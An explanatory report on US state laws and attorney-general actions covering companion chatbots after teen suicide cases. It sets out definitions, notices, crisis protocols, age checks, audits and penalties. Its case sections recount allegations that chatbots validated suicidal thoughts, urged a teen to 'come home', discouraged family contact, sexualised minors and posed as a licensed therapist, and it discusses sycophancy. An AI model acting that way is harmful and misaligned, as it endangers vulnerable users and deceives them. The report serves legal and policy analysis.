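# US state laws and attorney general actions on companion chatbots after suicide cases

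## How suicide cases led states to act

Companion chatbots are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs over repeated interactions. Several American teenagers died by suicide after long exchanges with such systems, and in 2025 US states began to regulate them, starting with New York in May. California followed in October with SB 243. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones. Over the same period, state attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers, wrote to chatbot companies, investigated them and sued some of them.

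The statutory duties fall on the operator, the person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, even if someone else built the underlying model. New York and California both require operators to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for responding when a user shows signs of self-harm or suicidal ideation (anything from passing thoughts of ending one's life to active planning). The protocol includes referring the user to a service such as 988, the national crisis line, which anyone in the United States can call or text.

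### What makes a chatbot a companion

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how the company markets it. In its bill analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several conversations.

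Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are plainly companion chatbots. They offer personas for friendship, romance or mentoring, and users can shape a persona's looks and character. Character.AI matters most to the history because the earliest lawsuits concern it. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. In August 2024, Google rehired both men and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The families also sued Google because, their lawyers argue, it shares responsibility for the technology.

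General assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can also act as companions, although their makers market them for many everyday tasks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), attributes this to design choices. Many of these systems write in the first person and use emotional language, and many carry information from one chat into the next, which can make the exchange feel like a relationship. In a 2024 report on its GPT-4o model, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, OpenAI described testers who wrote to the model as if they shared a bond with it ("This is our last day together").

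The remaining factor is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when that is false or harmful. It arises in training because developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The Assembly committee cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than answers from people did. A single exchange with a sycophantic system left participants more certain that they were right. They also trusted such systems more, which gives a company that profits from engagement little reason to remove the trait. The findings on certainty and trust concern disputes between people, not conversations with suicidal users. They make the mechanism that the families describe more plausible, but they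 cannot show that it caused any particular death.

Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots vary. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teens had used one. The Assembly committee, drawing on a report by Minnesota's attorney general, puts the share at roughly half, with 11% using one daily. The Future of Privacy Forum also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adult users credited a companion chatbot with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. That share is small and self-reported, but it is a reason for caution about outright bans, which no state had enacted by the end of the 2025 legislative sessions.

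### The cases that lawmakers cite

Three deaths come up most often. The public knows about the conversations largely from the families' complaints, and no court has tested those allegations at trial.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in October 2024. She alleged that the company failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship between her son and a chatbot, which caused him to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents that Duffy describes in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the bot encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee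 that the bot had also falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult. She described her suit as the first in the country to accuse an AI company of wrongful death over a suicide.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died in November 2023, and her family sued on September 15, 2025. They allege that Character.AI bots manipulated her emotions over several months, encouraged her to isolate herself and engaged her in sexual conversations. Their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center argue that the developers knowingly designed the bots to mimic human relationships. CBS News reported that Google and Apple had until recently rated the app as safe for children 12 and up.

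Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Unlike the other two cases, theirs involves a general assistant. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Tech Policy Press) reports that Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork, and that his parents allege GPT-4o then fostered a "sycophantic, psychological dependence" in him. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) quotes their claim that it displaced his family and friends by presenting itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam". They also allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's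 Suicide* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports their claim that OpenAI knowingly put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible.

Matthew and Maria Raine make seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), most of them based on long-established law. Two are for strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and two are for negligence. The others are a wrongful death claim, a "survival" claim that the parents bring in their son's place, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection law that covers deceptive business practices.

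Lawmakers have also cited other cases. In the best known, the family of a 17-year-old in Texas alleges that Character.AI bots encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

### Settlements and pending suits

A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Peralta case appears to be one of them, because its Law360 docket page, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), links it to the January agreement and mentions the suicides of two teenagers. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The federal court in Florida then dismissed Garcia's case. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI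 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalize the deal or, for good cause, reopen the case.

The case settled before trial, so no judge or jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. The main ruling, on May 21, 2025, only allowed the case to proceed, rejecting the company's free-speech defense for the time being. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim.

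The Raine suit against OpenAI was still open when Character.AI settled. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents families, announced three more suits against the company on October 16, 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in a San Francisco court who did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. As of early December 2026, no court has found that a chatbot caused a death.

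Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The bankruptcy court approved rules for a sale on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A Chapter 11 filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, so families with open claims against Character.AI may wait a long time for their cases to be resolved.

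### The order of events

New York's law came before the Raine case, and work on SB 243 had also begun by then, so the case could not have prompted either one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta dies |
| February 28, 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google |
| April 8, 2025 | A California Senate committee hears SB 243 |
| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
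| May 8, 2025 | New York lawmakers pass their companion chatbot provisions |
| August 2025 | Attorneys general write to chatbot companies |
| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 15, 2025 | Juliana Peralta's family sues Character.AI and Google |
| October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 |
| January 7, 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with families |
| January 8, 2026 | Kentucky becomes the first state to sue over chatbot harm |
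| September 10, 2026 | Governor Newsom signs Adam's Law |

The California and New York laws both grew out of the Character.AI cases. The California committee hearing took place three days before Adam Raine died. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited Setzer, the Florida teenager, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted press accounts of his death and of the Texas case. New York's lawmakers put their provisions into the state budget a month later. According to WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors*, they were concerned about minors who had become emotionally dependent on a bot, and about parents' allegations that chatbots had sympathized with children who wanted to kill their parents. Those allegations closely resemble the Texas complaint.

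The Raine suit may well have added pressure in the weeks before Newsom signed SB 243, but its influence is much clearer in the law that followed. When Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on minors, and promised to work on a new one the next year. The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119 quoted the Raine complaint at length, and the finished law bears Adam's first name.

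### Two tools: new statutes and existing consumer law

A statute sets duties in advance for every operator that meets its definition. An operator can violate it before anyone is harmed, for instance by having no crisis protocol. Statutes are slow to take effect because a legislature has to agree on the text and companies usually get time to prepare (New York gave them 180 days). Definitions also leave some cases unclear, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty over which general-purpose chatbots SB 243 covers.

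An attorney general can sue a chatbot company without a chatbot statute, because every state has a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices that covers chatbots as it does other products. If a company tells parents that its app is safe for children and knows otherwise, the attorney general can sue over that statement, including for conduct that predates any chatbot statute. The state has to prove that the company misled or mistreated consumers, but not that a chatbot caused a death, a question on which the families' suits have yet to produce a ruling. However, "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad terms that give operators little guidance on what a crisis protocol should contain, and a judgment against one company does not bind its competitors.

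Before suing, an attorney general can send an investigative demand, a formal order similar to a subpoena that requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions. A court can enforce the demand if the company refuses, but it is not an accusation or a finding of wrongdoing. It can give the state access to records that outsiders cannot see. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. A letter from attorneys general does not legally require a company to do anything, though a company that has received one will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

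SB 243 contains a private right of action, which lets injured people, and not only the government, sue under the law. They can ask a court to order the company to stop the violation, and can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus reasonable attorney's fees. The fixed minimum helps people whose losses are hard to quantify, and the fees make it easier to find a lawyer for a small claim. New York leaves enforcement of its companion chatbot law to the attorney general, so a parent there can report a missing crisis referral to that office, or sue for negligence as the Raines did, but cannot sue under the law itself.

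Attorneys general first sent letters and opened inquiries, then began filing lawsuits. Kentucky sued Character.AI one day after the settlement filing in Garcia's case. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identified the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. In Character.AI's bankruptcy case, a group of attorneys general has asked the court to protect minors and users' privacy before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

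## Which chatbots are covered and what every user is owed

An operator with users in both California and New York must comply with two overlapping but different statutes. New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025, and most of California's SB 243 followed in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition, general notice and crisis protocol, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so operators in California must still provide the notice and maintain the protocol for users of every age.

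### The two definitions

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), does not define "social needs" or "relationship".

New York's definition depends on design and behavior. Article 47, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces, covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all of the following:

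- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep it going
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a response to the user's prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The New York law seems to exclude a product that never asks unprompted emotional questions, even if its users become attached to it. California's law has no such condition, which is partly why the Future of Privacy Forum considers its definition slightly broader. Morrison Foerster treats the two laws as regulating "substantially the same category of systems", which is a fair description for Replika or Character.AI, but not one that the maker of a general assistant should rely on.

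Both states exclude customer-service bots and tools for internal business use. California also excludes some video-game characters and smart speakers, while New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Applied to four common products, the rules give roughly these results:

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant that remembers past chats | Probably within the law | Depends on whether it asks unprompted emotional questions, and on its design and marketing |
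| Customer-service bot | Outside, if the business uses it only for that | Outside, if the business uses it solely for that |
| Video-game character | Outside, if it can discuss only the game | No exclusion for games; within the law if it meets the full definition |
| Smart speaker | Outside, if it sustains no relationship and is unlikely to elicit emotional responses | No exclusion for speakers, but one that only takes commands does not meet the definition |

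General-purpose assistants are the hardest chatbots to classify. Trade groups led by TechNet complained in 2025 that California's definition covered general-purpose models. They asked whether a mock job interview would meet a "social need", and whether a model that can draw on earlier queries is sustaining a relationship. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its July 2025 analysis, *Companion chatbots*, that including general-purpose models was "essential" because people form intense attachments to them. The committee interpreted social needs as the need to belong, which friends, partners and relatives usually meet. On that reading, a mock interview would not meet a social need.

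The legislature kept the core definition the committee had defended but widened the exclusions. The July version excluded only customer-service bots, while the final law also excludes bots "used only" for purposes such as productivity, internal research or technical assistance. The law probably still covers ChatGPT, since many people use it for more than that, but the maker of a narrower work assistant could reasonably argue that its product is excluded.

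California's exclusion for games is also narrow. It covers only characters that are limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation about anything else. A character that can chat about a player's bad week at school is not excluded, although the law applies only if the character also meets the main definition. A smart speaker loses its exclusion if its assistant builds a relationship with the user over time.

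### Broader laws in other states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws as of September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count leaves out at least eight state laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots.

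Oregon's definition closely follows New York's, and Washington's follows California's but omits the phrase about social needs, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, describe the approach of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as the broadest, because it covers any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not the service can sustain a relationship. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in the same group. New York's law would not cover an assistant with no memory of earlier chats, but Colorado's could well cover it.

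Colorado's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) and Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, both use the word "primarily", which leaves some room for argument. A version of Iowa's Senate File 2417 refers instead to a service's "primary purpose". A company could argue that its assistant exists to complete tasks and that conversation is only the means, but an operator that offers one product nationwide would be unwise to rely on that argument.

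Exemptions can affect which chatbots a law covers as much as its definition does. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's. Every bill except Georgia's had an exemption for chatbots housed within another service, which could have let companies such as Google and Meta avoid the rules for popular chatbots. The most restrictive bills also allowed only the attorney general to sue.

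Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that lobbyists routinely give legislators complete bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers provision by provision and is "consistent on what they want to see".

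The similar wording makes some coordination likely, and Google tried to influence the text, but Transformer did not establish that Google wrote the bills. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions about the exemptions. Some of the bills changed or stalled. Colorado's passed only after a series of amendments, and Arizona was not among the 12 states in September. An exemption that appeared in a draft may therefore be missing from the enacted text, which operators would need to check before relying on it.

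### Notices to users

California's SB 243 requires a notice that a chatbot is not human only "if a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it was. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, but for adults the law does not say when it must appear or require the operator to repeat it. A chatbot with a human name and an invented childhood probably needs the notice, while a plainly labeled assistant may not. Every operator must also disclose, on the app or site where people use the chatbot, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

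New York requires operators to notify all users, whether or not anyone would be misled. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must give a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours during it. The enacted text requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, although Morrison Foerster says the notice must also state that the program cannot feel human emotions.

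If an adult in New York chats with a companion chatbot from noon until 7 p.m., the operator must give notices at noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. If the user returns at 9 p.m., the operator does not have to repeat the opening notice that day, but the statute does not specify whether the break restarts the three-hour clock. For the same noon-to-7 p.m. chat in California, the operator must give at least one notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and otherwise none.

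The July 2025 version of SB 243 had the same schedule as New York's law, for all users. The final version keeps the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. Washington, by contrast, will require operators from 2027 to give every user a notice at the start and every three hours, and to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human.

The evidence that reminders help isolated users is thin. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a Belgian man who died by suicide after coming to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person. A reminder directly addresses that kind of confusion. But the committee also mentioned a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to act like a neglectful boyfriend, and she almost certainly knew it was software. The committee said the bill was concerned with emotional entanglement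 as well as deception, yet its analysis cited no study of whether reminders reduce attachment.

It did cite a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which the few who used it as a companion reported more loneliness and less social contact. The survey cannot show whether the chatbot made them lonely or whether lonely people sought it out. A reminder might prompt a lonely user to call a friend, or it might spoil a rare source of comfort at a bad moment. New York's notices also run on a fixed schedule, with no exception for a user in crisis.

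### The crisis protocol

New York and California both prohibit operators from offering a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires the protocol to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when it detects them. California's protocol must include a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and must also prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. An operator in both states therefore needs to monitor the chatbot's messages as well as the user's.

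Neither statute specifies how quickly the referral must appear, whether the conversation must stop, or what should happen if the user keeps chatting after seeing the hotline number. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described "immediate interruption of the interaction" as part of California's protocol, but the enacted text does not require it. Oregon's law requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot should intervene further when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

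The Future of Privacy Forum points out that to detect suicidal ideation, operators may have to analyze and keep sensitive conversations about mental health, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but defines neither term, so each operator has to decide which remarks count as suicidal ideation.

California operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Starting July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must include the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year and the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing the chatbot from discussing it. It must not contain personal information. The first report would appear to cover 2026, so an operator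 that did not start counting referrals in January of that year may have incomplete data. New York does not require operators to publish their protocols or file reports.

The July 2025 version would instead have required figures on how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide with a user. The final law does not require the second figure, which bears directly on what the families allege.

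### What a count of referrals can show

A large number of referrals might mean that a protocol works well, that many users are in distress, or that the detector reacts to harmless remarks. Suppose, for example, that a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, and it refers each person its detector flags once. If the detector catches 90% of those at risk, the service refers 1,350 of them and misses 150. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, the service refers another 9,985 people. The operator would then report 11,335 referrals, of which about 12% went to people at risk.

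Two other detectors on the same service show how little the total reveals:

| Detector | At-risk users referred | At-risk users missed | Other users referred | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags about 1.06% | 750 | 750 | 10,585 | 11,335 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 1,350 | 150 | 1,997 | 3,347 |

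The second detector misses five times as many people as the first and produces the same report. The third is the best, but its low total might look like neglect. Wrong referrals are not necessarily a serious fault, because showing a hotline number to someone who does not need it does little harm. Missing 150 or 750 people matters far more, but the report does not count them or show whether anyone who received a referral got help.

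An independent auditor could estimate the misses by running test conversations through the system. The July 2025 version of SB 243 required regular third-party audits and a public summary of the results. TechNet and its allies objected that audits and annual reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without reducing risk much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that companies should not be "grading their own homework". It added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect self-harm, so it was reasonable to assume that they tracked the figures.

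The legislature removed the audits from SB 243 before passing it. Governing reported that the bill had narrowed considerably from its original draft and lost some support. Without the audits, California is left with a count that cannot show whether the protocol works. The audits might not have shown that either, because their stated purpose was to check compliance with the bill, and an auditor could have done that by confirming that a protocol existed and that referrals went out. Adam's Law brings back independent audits, but only for child safety.

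### Who can sue, and for how much

Under California's SB 243, only a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue, with minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. An adult who never saw a required notice but came to no harm would therefore probably have no claim. SB 243 does not name a public enforcer, but it preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so the attorney general can still use consumer protection law.

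New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. An operator that ran a companion for 30 days without a crisis protocol could face a penalty of up to $450,000. Penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund rather than to injured users, but the attorney general can also seek other remedies. The definition of an operator includes affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners that operate or provide the companion.

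How to count violations remains untested in both states. If a Californian chats with a deceptively human persona on 30 separate days without a notice, the operator may owe $1,000 for one violation or $30,000 for 30. In New York, an operator that lacks both a protocol and the required notices might owe two daily penalties instead of one, which would raise the 30-day maximum from $450,000 to $900,000. New York's law also does not say whether each affected user counts separately. If they do not, California's law could cost a large operator more, since 450 injured users with one violation each could recover $450,000 in total.

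TechNet and its allies wanted only the attorney general to enforce California's law. They argued that private suits would punish companies for trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a notice, and would encourage confidential settlements that other companies couldn't learn from. They also argued that a single regulator could give guidance. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 243, told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff and money to enforce such laws alone.

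Two groups backed by technology and venture capital firms preferred SB 243, even with its right to sue, to the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed, according to Pluribus News' *Tech groups back targeted AI chatbot regulation bill over broader approach*. Oregon has since adopted the same $1,000 minimum. In Washington, a violation will count as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets both the attorney general and individual consumers sue.

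## What operators owe to children

SB 243 gives extra protection only to users the operator "knows" are minors. The California Legislature's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119 lists the operator's three duties to these users. The operator must disclose that they are interacting with AI. It must by default remind them, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

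California's SB 243 requires extra protections for minors only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. If a 17-year-old in California opens a companion chatbot in a web browser and never states an age, the operator owes the teenager only what it owes an adult, mainly a crisis protocol and, if the chatbot could pass for human, a notice that it is AI. If the teenager later mentions a high school exam, it is unclear whether the operator then "knows". The law does not require operators to ask users their age, and an operator that does ask takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by not asking.

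### A ban or a set of rules

AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behaviors, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions (California Legislature, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025). Its supporters could say that the September amendments had already met the main objections by dropping several provisions and confining the bill to "the most egregiously harmful behaviors".

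In his veto message, Governor Newsom wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). The disagreement is largely about the words "foreseeably capable". Developers cannot fully predict what a language model will write, and determined users can often get around its safeguards. Few operators could therefore have offered minors a chatbot at all if courts read the words strictly. A looser reading would have excluded only products with poor safeguards, but operators would have had to guess how a court would read the bill.

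In early 2026, Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that sponsored AB 1064, joined with OpenAI, which the Raine family was suing at the time, to propose a California ballot measure containing a full set of chatbot rules. A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations criticized both the measure and the process, and argued that the rules should go through the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort before a vote. SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023, built on the measure's framework.

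### Checking a user's age

Adam's Law (Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026, chaptered text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to apply the child protections to everyone, so an operator cannot avoid those protections by not knowing which users are children. The law requires little else of an operator that checks ages and excludes minors, beyond publishing a description of how it checks.

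Checking a user's age is fairly simple when the chatbot is in an app. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems to collect a user's age when the user sets up an account. The app developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. Once the signal arrives, the law treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age group.

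The 17-year-old using a browser may produce no such signal. The operator must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed rules for that determination in May 2026 and planned to finalize them by the end of the year. Under the proposal, operators could use facial age estimation, government identification or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but they could not rely on a user's own statement of age. Facial estimation is least reliable for users near 18, since an error of one year can classify a 17-year-old as an adult.

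An operator that chooses not to check users' ages must keep the parental default settings on for adults too, because it can lift them only for users it actually knows are adults. It may lose many adult customers as a result.

### The duties to child users

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risks to them and take reasonable measures against any it finds. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child", serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must describe how the operator tested for each risk and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. The operator must also publish a child safety policy.

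Adam's Law adds a crisis protocol for children to the one that covers all users. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach 988 or an equivalent line, or both. It cannot notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it contacts a parent. The 17-year-old has no linked parent, so the operator would have to offer the direct connection.

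The June 25 version of the bill required a default notice to a linked parent within 12 hours whenever the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. Under the final law, an operator can comply in an emergency without telling a linked parent anything. Under a separate provision, once an operator has given a parent such a notice, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It must also notify a parent, where practicable, if it has not already done so. This partly addresses Megan Garcia's complaint that she could not read her son's last messages, but existing privacy law still determines whether a parent can read the saved conversations.

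The default settings would change the teenager's use of the chatbot most visibly:

- The operator must limit a single session to one hour and total use of its companion chatbots to two hours a day.
- It must turn off push notifications.
- It must turn off memory of earlier conversations. For users aged 16 and over, it can leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the safety measures.

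Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must also let parents of children under 16 block access completely. The two-hour limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager who reaches it can move to another company's chatbot.

The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing 14 kinds of output, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Others reflect what families have alleged, such as simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to an appropriate adult. The chatbot must not claim to be conscious or human, and it must not try to diagnose or treat the child unless federal regulators oversee it as a medical device. Operators also cannot sell a child's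 personal information or use what a child says in a chat to target advertising, but they can show ads that match an interest in a product the child expresses during the session.

Sycophancy was the hardest of these to define. The June version prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses, defined as validation whose primary purpose or effect was to optimize engagement and which was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. A transcript alone might not have been enough to prove such effects. The final law instead covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which a prosecutor can at least judge by reading the conversation. This definition is still vague at the margins. It may also be too narrow, because a chatbot that calmly agrees with a teenager's hopeless view of the future is being sycophantic without flattering anyone.

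### When the duties begin

SB 243's rules for minors appear to lapse six months before most of their replacements apply. Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. Its sections on crisis response, default settings, prohibited outputs and advertising do not apply until July 1.

| Date | What changes in California |
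|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 243's three duties to known minors end; the age assurance duty begins |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, child crisis protocols, default settings, output limits and data limits begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for operators' first interface tests with children and parents, and for the attorney general's public complaint system |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audit of existing chatbots at operators with revenue of $500 million or more |
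| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

In April 2027, an operator could know that a user is 17 and have no duty under either statute to remind that user to take a break. The general notice, the all-user crisis protocol and consumer protection law would still apply. A prosecutor might argue that an operator that does not check ages must already apply the child protections to everyone, because the section that takes effect in January includes that alternative to age checks. The operator would reply that the protections are not yet in effect. The legislature could settle the matter with a short amendment, and an operator can avoid the question by keeping its SB 243 reminders running until July.

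By the July 2026 hearing, SB 243 had been in force for six months and operators had yet to file an annual report, so California had no record of how the law was working. That is one objection to the whole bill, but the reports do not have to separate minors from adults, so waiting for them would have shown little about children. The committee's analysis relied instead on reported deaths and on measures that companies had already adopted. OpenAI had announced linked parent accounts and alerts for acute distress, and Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18, which makes it harder to argue that the duties are unworkable.

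### Audits, penalties and private suits

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that it imposed disproportionate costs on startups. The legislature made large concessions on audits, which the June version required every year. The final law requires the first audit by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later, and then one every two years. It also requires an extra audit before a substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, the kind of product that prompted these laws, but not the largest general assistants, whose makers must pay for audits.

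The auditor must examine whether the operator has followed its policies and what testing it did on its safeguards. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Both versions set the same deadlines, but the one that applies without AB 1405 has its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

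Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that left push notifications on for 1,000 children could face a penalty of up to $5 million if it was negligent, or up to $15 million if it acted intentionally.

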